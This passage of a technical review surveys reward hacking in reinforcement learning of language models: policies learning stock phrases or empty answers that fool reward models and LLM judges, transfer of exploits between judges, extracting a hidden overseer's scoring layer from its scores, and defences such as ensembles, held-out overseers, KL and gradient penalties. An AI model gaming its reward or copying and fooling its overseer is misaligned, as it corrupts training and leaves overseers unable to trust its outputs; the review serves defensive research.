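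The second guarantee can be very loose. In the earlier example with five members and 1,000 outputs, it bounds the average loss at 4.93. Picking an output at random would lose only 3.24, and picking the highest-scoring one loses about 0.54. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of outputs, and the actual loss was never more than 12% of the bound.

Afrin and Shihab extend the proof to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and have equally thin tails given everything the search has learned. A policy that discovers an exploit and repeats it breaks this condition, because the errors on its next outputs will predictably be positive. They state that their results don't cover policy training in which the condition fails.

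Their experiments with real reward models used much weaker optimization. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems from the test set, and five reward models scored them. The mean of all five scores selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, chosen on separate data. None of the more elaborate combination rules exceeded 10.8%. The differences from the mean were too small to distinguish from chance. The five-model mean beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points. The language model rarely solved these problems, so there was little room for any rule to do better.

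Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify the ensemble's error from data without assuming the shape of its distribution. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of answers the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the certificate ruled nothing out. They estimate that a useful certificate would require about 100,000 pairs.

Measuring shared error is difficult because researchers often use another model's scores as the true quality. Suppose five judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference model's own error has a variance of 0.5. Subtracting the reference score from every judge's score puts the reference's error into all five differences. Each difference then has a variance of 1.5, each pair has a covariance of 0.5, and the judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.33. If the reference shares the judges' mistakes, the subtraction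 removes them, and the judges' errors appear less correlated than they are. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with unrelated errors would solve the problem, but two they tried on open-ended prompts ranked outputs in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.21.

### A mixed group of judges in training

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested a mixed ensemble of judges in a long training run. In an earlier run with a single judge, the policy had ended up writing stock phrases about its answer being the only logical conclusion, or repeating the answer over and over. The researchers then added three frozen judges from other developers to the original judge, which was the policy itself. Each judge was asked whether the solution was correct, and the reward was the average of the four judges' log-probabilities of answering "Yes".

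This rule gives one low probability a lot of influence. If three judges put the probability at 0.99 and the fourth at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.31. The policy therefore needed high probabilities from nearly all the judges to earn a high reward.

With four judges, the reward rose more smoothly than with one, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the combined reward kept rising. The policy returned to stock reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong. The experiment used one small policy and four small judges on one set of math problems, so stronger judges might resist exploitation for longer. Still, revealing the true answer to a single judge for 1% of the prompts had largely prevented the collapse, while adding three judges did not.

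### What disagreement can reveal

The penalized mean relies on disagreement as a warning of error. To see which errors it can detect, split each member's error into a part c that all the members share and a part u_i of its own, so that e_i = c + u_i. If these parts are independent of each other, then

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

E[s²] = ((k − 1)/k) · Var(u).

Only the first formula includes the shared part, which appears there in full. With ρ = 0.3, σ = 1 and five members, the expected variance between scores is 0.56, and doubling every shared error would not change it.

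Suppose all five members of an ensemble give an answer a score of 2. The answer may deserve a 2, or every member may have overrated an answer that deserves a 0. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based only on the members' scores can distinguish these cases without further assumptions or outside evidence of quality.

Disagreement may also be a poor guide to the errors that members don't share. Bukharin and colleagues tested this before building Adv-RM, using two reward models trained on the same data with different seeds. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary outputs from the starting policy and −0.70 on outputs from the adversarial policy. They conclude that high disagreement signals a bad output, but small differences in disagreement carry little information about quality. Penalizing disagreement throughout training would therefore add noise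 to the reward for ordinary outputs.

The second correlation, −0.70, partly measures how well the second model recognizes bad outputs. The adversarial policy earns reward for low scores from that model, so more disagreement on the policy's outputs usually means a lower score from the second model. The paper also uses the same symbol for both the absolute difference between the scores and the first score minus λ times the second, and it's unclear which measure of disagreement the correlations refer to.

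These results suggest applying a penalty only when disagreement is well above its normal range. For example, the reward could be r̄ − λ·max(0, s − s₀), where s₀ is a level that the starting policy's outputs rarely exceed. Ordinary outputs would then keep their mean score, while outputs that only some members overrate would still lose reward. Adv-RM uses such a threshold to select its training pairs. The success of the variance penalty in the 2023 experiments is consistent with this, since optimization there had pushed the members' scores much further apart than they were at the start.

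### What cheaper ensembles preserve

Pretraining a separate language model for each member is far too expensive for most developers, and running several large reward models on every output is also expensive. Fu and Xue (2026) found in *UMM-RM* that an ensemble of four took about four times as long to train as a single reward model and 4.04 times as long to score outputs. Designs that need less compute share more weights between members, which limits how different the members' errors can be.

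| Design | What differs between members | Gives a measure of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | All the weights, including the pretrained features | Yes |
| Separate fine-tuning | Changes made during fine-tuning | Yes |
| Low-rank members | Small sets of added weights | Yes |
| Shared model with several scoring layers | Only the final layer | Yes |
| Weight averaging | Changes made during fine-tuning, before averaging | No |
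| Merged experts | Copies of some layers, before merging | No |

Low-rank members save memory because they share one frozen model and each stores only a small adapter. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that they still add memory and computation, and proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model instead. Sharing everything except the scoring layer takes even less memory and computation than using low-rank members. But member i's score is then w_i·h, where h is the internal representation that all members share, so if h doesn't capture a difference between two outputs, no member's score can reflect it.

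Weight averaging fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into one model, so scoring an output takes only as much compute as running a single model. If the members differed only in a linear scoring layer, this would be identical to averaging their scores. For whole networks it only approximates that average, and it generally requires members that started from the same pretrained weights, because corresponding weights in separately pretrained networks have different functions. It therefore excludes the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It also produces only one score, so trainers can't take the minimum across members or penalize disagreement among them.

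Fu and Xue's method creates the variety inside one model. It makes eight copies, or experts, of some of the model's layers. One of them, the shared expert, is always active, and the model chooses a few of the other seven for each token. After training on preference data, the method merges all eight into a single set of layers. In the standard setup, the shared expert has 75% of the weight in the merged model, and the other seven average 3.6% each. Since all eight start as identical copies and learn from the same data, there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

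The merged model nevertheless generally led to higher gold rewards than weight averaging or four-member ensembles using the mean, minimum or variance penalty. This was with a 1.1-billion-parameter base model and four or six active experts in addition to the shared one. It took about twice as long to train as a single reward model, but scoring outputs took no longer. However, the gold reward still fell after its peak. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models under test, so it may have shared their errors.

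A separate judge, GPT-4.1 nano, found a smaller advantage. It preferred the policy trained with the six-expert version in 22.0% of comparisons and the policy trained with the mean of four reward models in 17.6%, and the rest were ties. With the four-expert version, the mean won 17.1% to 11.8%. The merged model can't detect disagreement during policy training, so any benefit must come from a better single score. Fu and Xue suggest that merging smooths out the experts' individual errors, but did not measure how correlated those errors were.

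## Whether hiding the overseer's weights protects it

Secrecy limits the information an optimizer can get about an overseer's errors but doesn't fix them. If developers hide the weights, the optimizer loses the gradient but still gets scores. If they hide the scores too, they can use the overseer only to measure the resulting policy, not to train it. Developers can also conceal which model does the scoring, so that nobody can practice exploiting a copy, or that a further check exists.

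Policy-gradient training of language models doesn't need the overseer's weights. The empty openers, invented refusals and stock phrases described earlier all emerged from training on scores alone, so hiding the weights is not enough to protect the overseer. It could still prevent or delay some exploits.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle. A key makes a good secret because it is short, its owner can easily replace it if it leaks, and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the correct key.

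An optimizer can fool an overseer without ever learning its weights. An attempt that nearly succeeds often earns a higher score, which helps the optimizer improve its next one. Replacing the weights takes another training run, and a new overseer trained on the same data may well repeat the old one's mistakes.

FAR AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns against relying on obscurity to protect an AI overseer. It distinguishes three levels of knowledge about the overseer: a general idea of how developers might evaluate a model (black box), the ability to submit queries (gray box), and possession of the weights and source code (white box). The essay argues that future AI systems may be more creative than human researchers, who have often fooled models with black-box knowledge alone. For example, the exploit that FAR AI's researchers and their collaborators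 found in the Go program KataGo also worked on two other programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

The same essay also gives part of the case for secrecy. The adversary may be only a "relatively stupid optimization process" such as stochastic gradient descent. Such a process reinforces what the policy already happens to write. It doesn't plan attacks, look for a public copy of the overseer or study its architecture. Hiding the weights also rules out the more efficient search described earlier, in which one backward pass replaced about a thousand scorings.

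*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) supports this view. Before training, its researchers recorded how exposed each judge was to particular loopholes, then used that exposure to predict which ones reinforcement learning would exploit. They tracked 462 loophole patterns over 33 main runs and saw one take hold 14 times. In a separate run, the policy gave one exploitable kind of answer only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and training never made it common. An optimizer with access to the judge's gradient might have found that loophole anyway.

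Hiding the overseer's weights protects only against exploits that the policy rarely produces by chance. The protection would also weaken if the policy could run its own search for exploits. According to the FAR AI essay, a system's ability to exploit an overseer depends on its computing resources, which could range from its own network to a large cluster.

### What a million verdicts reveal

Training reveals far too little information to reconstruct an overseer's weights from scratch. A yes/no verdict conveys at most one bit, so a million verdicts convey at most a million. An overseer with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 112 billion bits, over 100,000 times as many.

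Specifying an exploit takes much less information than specifying the overseer's weights. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so specifying a 20-token exploit takes about 332 bits. A million binary verdicts can carry up to a million bits, enough to specify about 3,000 such exploits.

These figures are upper limits, and the information a search gains depends on whether the judge gives partial credit for near misses. There are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens. If only one of them fooled the judge and near misses got no credit, a million random attempts would almost certainly all fail. But if each correct token raised the score independently, an optimizer could try every token in every position and assemble the exploit in at most 2 million scorings. Many exploits also work in many different forms. If one output in a thousand fools the judge, finding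 one takes about ten bits of information and a thousand samples.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows how few scores can be enough. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school math problems, using frozen judges that did not see the right answers. To track hacking, Wang calculates a fooled fraction,

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and f₀ is that share before training. A judge that starts by accepting 45% of wrong answers and later accepts 72.5% has an h of 0.5, halfway from its starting point to accepting everything.

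With a policy of 0.5 billion parameters and a judge of 1.5 billion, h typically reached 0.5 after 19 training steps. Each step used 64 answers, so the policy had received about 1,240 scores by then. By the end of training, the judge accepted 99% of the wrong answers, and the policy's accuracy on held-out problems had fallen from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, h took about 90 steps, or 5,750 scores, to reach 0.5, and in one of four runs it never did. The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in the setup or the arithmetic, so the policies didn't need to find any unusual string.

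### Exploits that carry over between overseers

An optimizer can also search for exploits in a model it can inspect, then try them on the hidden one. The exploits should transfer more often when the two models share training data or a pretrained model, because they then share more errors, as members of an ensemble do. Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same base model, so the policy's starting weights could stand in for the overseer.

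Bukharin and colleagues tested answers that Adv-RM had found against one large reward model on the others, and the attacks transferred little. Those involving Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model transferred weakly, and those on either of the two Nemotron models did not transfer to the other. Taken at face value, this suggests that a hidden reward model is fairly safe from exploits found against other models.

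However, Adv-RM's search partly guarantees this result. Because it rewards disagreement with a second reward model, it discards exploits that work on both. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model was the second model in the attacks on Skywork and on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, so the search selected those attacks for failing on it. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model itself used an in-house second model, so its failure to transfer to the larger Nemotron is better evidence, although the in-house model may have resembled the larger Nemotron. A cleaner test would search against one reward model alone and then score the results with the others.

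The search in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had no such penalty. The language model Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou made it answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors to exploit. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

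Zhou then gave the policy's answers from before and after training to judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted. The last column applies Wang's formula to these rates.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Fooled fraction h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
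| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including the four whose scores were not used in training. In percentage points, acceptance rose more for the two larger Qwen models than for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if related models share more errors. The fooled fraction fits this pattern less well. Gemma already accepted so many wrong answers before training that its rate had little room to rise, but it rose by a larger share of that room than Qwen3-14B's did. Hacking also transferred from Gemma to Qwen. When Zhou used Gemma as both policy and judge, three of five runs ended in hacking. Zhou rechecked two of those three with Qwen3-4B, whose acceptance of wrong answers rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other.

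Wang found less transfer. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge barely affected a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, with an h of 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. Answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges transferred partly, with values between 0.07 and 0.36, though some of these values come from correct answers misread as wrong. The Llama judge also had many exploitable errors, since policies trained directly against it reached an h of 0.80 to 0.83, but these were different from the errors found by training against the small Qwen judge.

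Wang's experiment also doesn't show that an overseer is safer if it comes from a different model family than the policy. The same small Qwen policy reached an h of 0.37 against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 against an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 against a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. The Qwen judge resisted exploitation best, probably because it was the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training.

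The simplest exploits work on the widest range of judges. The empty responses that Zhao and colleagues tested fooled many kinds of judges, including GPT-4o, whose weights are secret. An attacker who can't inspect an overseer can start with tricks that have worked before, and a policy whose pretraining data described such tricks may already produce some of them.

### Copying an overseer through its answers

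Someone with enough answers from a hidden model can train a copy of it, which is called model extraction. Of the many published attacks, some reproduced small classifiers almost exactly from their numerical outputs, and others recovered the final layer of commercial language models whose interfaces returned detailed probabilities. Nobody has published a method that recovers all the weights of a large language model from its answers, but a copy can be useful without having the same weights.

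Extracting the overseer is much easier if the optimizer already knows most of its weights. Suppose developers take a public language model, leave its weights unchanged and train only a final layer that computes the score r = w·h + b, where h is the model's internal representation of an answer. If h contains 4,096 numbers, the only unknowns are the 4,096 entries of w and the constant b. With exact scores for 4,097 suitably varied answers, the optimizer can find them all by solving linear equations, which gives it white-box access. Rounding the scores raises the number of answers needed. Developers usually fine-tune the whole model, however, and then h is no longer public and this method gives only an approximation.

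VARD and SQDF, the image-generation methods described earlier, already copy the overseer in a looser sense by training a substitute on its scores. Hiding the weights doesn't prevent this.

Data from Liu and colleagues show how well a copy can imitate a judge, although they did not set out to test extraction. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 examples graded by the gold judge. After training, agreement between the gold judge and a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only scores rose from 41.7 to 87.8 out of 100.

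High agreement with the gold judge did not ensure that exploits transferred to it. Policies learned exploits that also fooled the gold judge when they trained against judges that had imitated its written reasoning, but not when they trained against judges that had learned only from its scores. Yet among the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the two kinds agreed with the gold judge almost equally well (85.9 and 85.1). This suggests that developers who want to keep an overseer secret should hide its written reasoning as carefully as its weights.

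### An overseer that training never uses

The strongest form of secrecy hides the overseer's scores as well as its weights. Developers train the policy with one overseer and use a second only to measure the result. No update pushes the policy toward the second overseer's errors, so the second overseer can reveal an exploit that works only on the first.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They measured progress with a held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

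With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

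This kind of measurement works only if developers interpret it correctly. Yang and colleagues treated only a growing gap between their two judges' scores as a sign of hacking. They did not draw conclusions from the size of the gap, because the stronger judge was not ground truth either.

A held-out overseer is no longer fully separate from training if developers act on its results. The FAR AI essay mentions using it to decide when to abort a run or change its settings, and compares the result to researchers overfitting to a test set. Suppose developers save 20 checkpoints that each have a true pass rate of 50%, test each on 1,000 fresh prompts, and keep the one that scores highest. Each measurement has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the chosen checkpoint will look about 3 points better than it is. This selection also favors any behavior the held-out overseer overrates, though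 one choice among 20 applies far less pressure than thousands of training updates.

Consulting the held-out overseer less often reduces this pressure. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that can help and needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely the same answers were without the criteria. The difference shrank as training taught the policy to satisfy the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, this signal closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. Developers could use it to choose a stopping point and save the panel for a final check.

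### Reusing a held-out test without wearing it out

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied how a test set becomes less reliable when people keep adapting to its results. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers, and each submission receives an exact score. Someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers, reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test but about 50% on any other, because each score reveals a little about this test's hidden answers and the vote combines that information.

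Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a limit on this damage. Suppose that any measurement chosen in advance would be misleading with a probability of at most β. After someone has seen k bits of answers, those answers could have led to at most 2^k different choices of the next measurement. The probability that the next one is misleading is therefore at most

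2^k · β.

If the pass rate to be measured is chosen in advance, the chance that an estimate from 10,000 independent prompts is off by more than 5 points is at most 2e^(−50), or about 4 × 10^(−22). After the test has given 60 one-bit answers, the bound rises to about 0.04%, and after 72 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Covering the million verdicts of a training run would require about 139 million prompts under the same bound. The bound describes the worst case, but it explains why a test can stay reliable when queried occasionally but not when used daily as a training reward.

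Answers reveal much less about a held-out test when they rarely change. Suppose developers ask 1,000 times whether the test has exposed a problem, and stop after the third "yes". Only about 167 million sequences of answers are possible, so recording one takes about 27 bits instead of 1,000. Dwork and colleagues build two procedures on this idea. The better known, Thresholdout, adds random noise.

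1. A developer proposes a measurement, such as a policy's average score, and the procedure computes it on a public set of examples and on a hidden one.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the procedure adds noise, it returns the public average. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden average with noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget of such alarms.
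4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The number of measurements Thresholdout can handle grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of alarms grows more slowly than the square of the set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out this limit on failed hypotheses and proposes an alternative that releases only yes/no answers.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar procedure for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a contestant can improve by that margin only about 1/η times. Recording when each improvement happened and what the new score was takes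 at most

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η) bits

for t submissions. With η = 0.05 and 1,000 submissions, that is about 358 bits. An ordinary leaderboard that shows percentages to one decimal place could reveal about 10,000. Doubling the number of submissions adds just 22 bits to the Ladder's total.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), ignoring smaller terms, for k submissions and n test examples, while the error of ordinary leaderboards can grow with √k. In their simulated attack, an ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. The two leaderboards were nearly the same on submissions from a real competition, where little overfitting had occurred. The guarantee also requires a large test set, with about 50,000 examples needed to keep the error within 10 points in the example above.

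A laboratory could apply the Ladder to a held-out overseer by revealing a checkpoint's score only when it clearly beats the best score so far. All the overseer's users would have to share one record of the best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so ten teams with separate records would need ten times as many examples.

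### Errors that more prompts can't remove

These guarantees cover only the error that comes from testing on a limited sample. When a held-out overseer measures a policy, the total error has two parts:

measured score − true quality = (measured score − overseer's average over all prompts) + (overseer's average − true quality).

More prompts, coarser answers and added noise help control the first part. None of them affects the second part, which contains every mistake the held-out overseer makes about this policy's outputs. In a competition the second part is zero because the hidden labels are correct by definition, but an overseer's labels are its own judgments and can be wrong.

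In Zhou's experiment, the judge's own error was about 60 percentage points, while the sampling error of its pass rate on 1,319 test questions was about 1 point. The judge, Qwen3-14B, never scored an answer during training, so nothing about it could leak to the policy. Its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers imply that it would have reported a pass rate of about 65% before training and 80% after, although the policy's true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

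Training against several overseers can make a hidden one easier to fool. When Zhou rewarded the policy only for answers that three judges from different model families all accepted, the share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, a held-out judge, rose from 56% to 85%. A fourth judge is more likely to accept an answer that three others accept, whether or not it is correct.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the training judge and the panel can also share an error because they use the same lists of criteria. When gpt-oss-120b was the training judge, its score and the panel's rose together. But strong judges without the lists preferred the untrained model, and rated the trained policy's answers lower for factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. The criteria mostly rewarded an answer for including things, so the policy wrote longer answers with more claims. A held-out overseer that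 uses the same criteria as the training overseer can't detect what the criteria leave out.

A growing gap between the two overseers' scores is therefore good evidence of hacking, but agreement between them is only weak evidence that the policy is sound. The held-out check must use information that the training overseer doesn't use. Zhou compared each final answer with a known solution, which never appeared in any judge's prompt or affected training. Developers usually have no such solution for open-ended tasks.

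Zhou also found a change to the judge that worked without a reference solution. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the answer before judging, it accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepts only an exact match. Zhou used this version as the training reward, and in three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

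The stricter version comes close to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle. Even a policy that knew the judge's weights could not influence an answer that the judge produces without seeing the policy's. It could only copy the judge's mistakes, and the judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of these problems. The method requires tasks whose answers can be matched exactly and a judge that can solve them. Zhou also tested programming problems, selecting the best of 16 candidates. Requiring an 8-billion-parameter judge to commit to its own solution first reduced the gap between the pass rate it reported and the true one from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

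## Keeping the policy where the overseer is accurate

An overseer's errors do no harm if training never leads the policy to outputs it misjudges. Several methods therefore restrict the policy instead of changing the overseer. SignCert-PO, for example, gives less weight to answers whose advantage could easily change sign. Each method assumes something about where the overseer is accurate and rules out some good outputs along with the exploits.

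### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty assumes that the overseer is accurate on outputs the starting policy was likely to produce. This is often reasonable, because developers usually collect training comparisons on such outputs. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a known formula for the policy that best satisfies the penalized objective. With penalty strength λ, the probability of an output y is proportional to

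π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

Suppose the starting policy produces a certain exploit once in a million outputs, and the overseer scores it 2 points above everything else. With λ = 0.2, the best policy produces the exploit about 2% of the time. With λ = 0.1, exploits outnumber all other outputs by 485 to 1. The penalty can suppress a rare exploit, but only if λ is large enough given how rare the exploit is and how high it scores.

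It offers much less protection against errors among common outputs. If two outputs are equally likely under π_ref, the ratio of their new probabilities is exp((r₁ − r₂)/λ), which depends only on the overseer's scores and λ. If the overseer scores the worse output 0.5 points higher, λ = 0.1 makes that output 148 times as likely as the better one. Raising λ to 1 lowers the ratio to 1.6, but it weakens the overseer's correct preferences just as much, and no value of λ makes the better output more likely than the worse one.

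The toy overseer that overrated padding shows how a KL penalty resembles early stopping. Suppose the policy's outputs scatter with a fixed spread around a center (u, v), where u is useful detail and v is padding. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then proportional to u² + v², and the policy maximizes r − c(u² + v²), where c grows with λ. The maximum is at u = 1/(1 + c), v = 2/(1 + c), which is on the line v = 2u that the unpenalized optimizer follows. Setting c = 4 therefore gives the same result as stopping at u = 0.2, where true quality peaks at 9.2, and setting c = 1.5 gives the same result as stopping at u = 0.4, where true quality has fallen back to its starting value. Neither method can reach the best output, which has full detail, no padding and a quality of 10.

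*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that image generators follow roughly the same path in training with and without a KL penalty, though this need not hold in general. Rewards based on human preferences led to recurring styles, colors and templates, while rewards that check for specific objects led to simplified or missing backgrounds. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. The paper concludes that the penalty mainly changes how long optimization takes. The similarity was judged by looking at images and the hacking wasn't measured, so the penalty could still have a moderate benefit at equal reward.

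Early stopping requires developers to know when true quality has peaked, which the training score doesn't show. The same paper found that adding a human-preference reward to the object-checking reward delayed hacking and made it milder. With enough training, the shortcuts could still dominate, so the paper still recommends early stopping.

Both methods also limit what the policy can learn. He et al. trained an image generator to draw between one and nine objects, then tested it on ten. Before training, the model drew the right number 28% of the time for one to nine objects and 1% of the time for ten. After 2,000 steps without a KL penalty, these figures rose to 77% and 28%. With a penalty of 0.04, they reached only 41% and 9%, because the penalty kept the policy close to a starting model that could hardly do the new task.

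### Penalizing only suspicious outputs

GARDO tries to avoid this drawback by applying the KL penalty to only about 10% of the outputs in each batch. To choose them, He and colleagues calculate the share of the batch that an image outscores on the proxy reward, then subtract the average share it outscores on two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy but 30% and 40% on the others gets 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The penalty applies to the images with the highest values, because their proxy scores are the least trustworthy. Unlike the disagreement penalties used with ensembles, this method leaves the reward itself unchanged.

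GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. If an image has a positive advantage, GARDO multiplies that advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group, which encourages variety.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, color and position. HPSv3 is a human-preference model that they did not use in training.

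| Training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Selective penalty and resets | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Selective penalty, resets and diversity term | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The selective penalty reached nearly the same proxy reward as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. *Explicit Critic Guidance* found no such difference for an ordinary KL penalty. A likely reason is that GARDO's two extra reward models help identify images that the proxy overrates. The uniform penalty still gave the best HPSv3 score, but with a much lower proxy reward. The table doesn't separate the effect of the selective penalty from that of the resets.

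GARDO uses Aesthetic and ImageReward to select images, but the paper also lists both among its supposedly unseen measures of quality, so HPSv3 is better evidence. GARDO assumes that the extra models don't share the proxy's errors, and it doesn't penalize errors they do share. It also discourages good images that only the proxy scores highly.

Replacing the reference model weakens the original protection. If training converges before every reset, i rounds with strength λ produce the same policy as one round with strength λ/i. In the one-in-a-million example, λ = 0.5 keeps the exploit below one output in 10,000 after one round. After five rounds, the effective strength is 0.1, and nearly every output is the exploit.

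### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't require the policy to stay near its starting point. They assume that many exploits lie on sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy greatly changes its average score J(θ). Their method maximizes

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

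where γ sets the strength of the penalty on steep gradients. Each update has three steps:

1. Sample outputs, score them and compute the policy gradient g.
2. Move the weights temporarily by a small multiple ε of g, and compute a second gradient g′ from the same outputs.
3. Update the original weights in the direction g − 2γ(g′ − g)/ε, with constant factors absorbed into γ.

Suppose a policy with a single weight is at the foot of a sharp peak, where the slope is g = 1. If a step with ε = 0.01 steepens the slope to g′ = 1.05, then (g′ − g)/ε = 5. The update shrinks from 1 to 0.2 with γ = 0.08 and reverses with γ = 0.12. Near the top, the slope decreases as the policy climbs, so the same correction speeds up the climb. The penalty is therefore better at keeping a policy off a sharp peak than at getting it down from one.

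The extra gradient adds little to the training time because generating text takes most of it. In one mathematics experiment, sampling the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened the weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

The theory links flat peaks to reward accuracy in two stages. The first considers a policy whose outputs are continuous and normally distributed with a fixed spread, and a proxy reward whose slope changes only gradually. If small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the average score, the policy rarely produces "sharp pairs", meaning two outputs within a distance δ of each other whose proxy scores differ by more than K. The second stage assumes that the true reward has a slope limit L and that K is greater than Lδ. A sharp pair must then reflect an error in the proxy, and the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the true reward's loss by at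 least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

where P is the probability of drawing a sharp pair. For K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013.

This is a lower bound on the error, so sharp pairs guarantee that the proxy is inaccurate, but a proxy without them can be inaccurate too. A gradient penalty would help with the toy overseer's fine ripples but wouldn't fix the padding error, because that overseer's score has a smooth peak, where the gradient is zero. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor flat exploits, though they didn't observe this. The assumptions also fit text poorly, because text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance.

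They compared the methods using Qwen2.5 policies. For general instructions, the table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. For grade-school arithmetic, it shows accuracy on held-out problems. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the true answer and scored responses from 1 to 5.

| Task and source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
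|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
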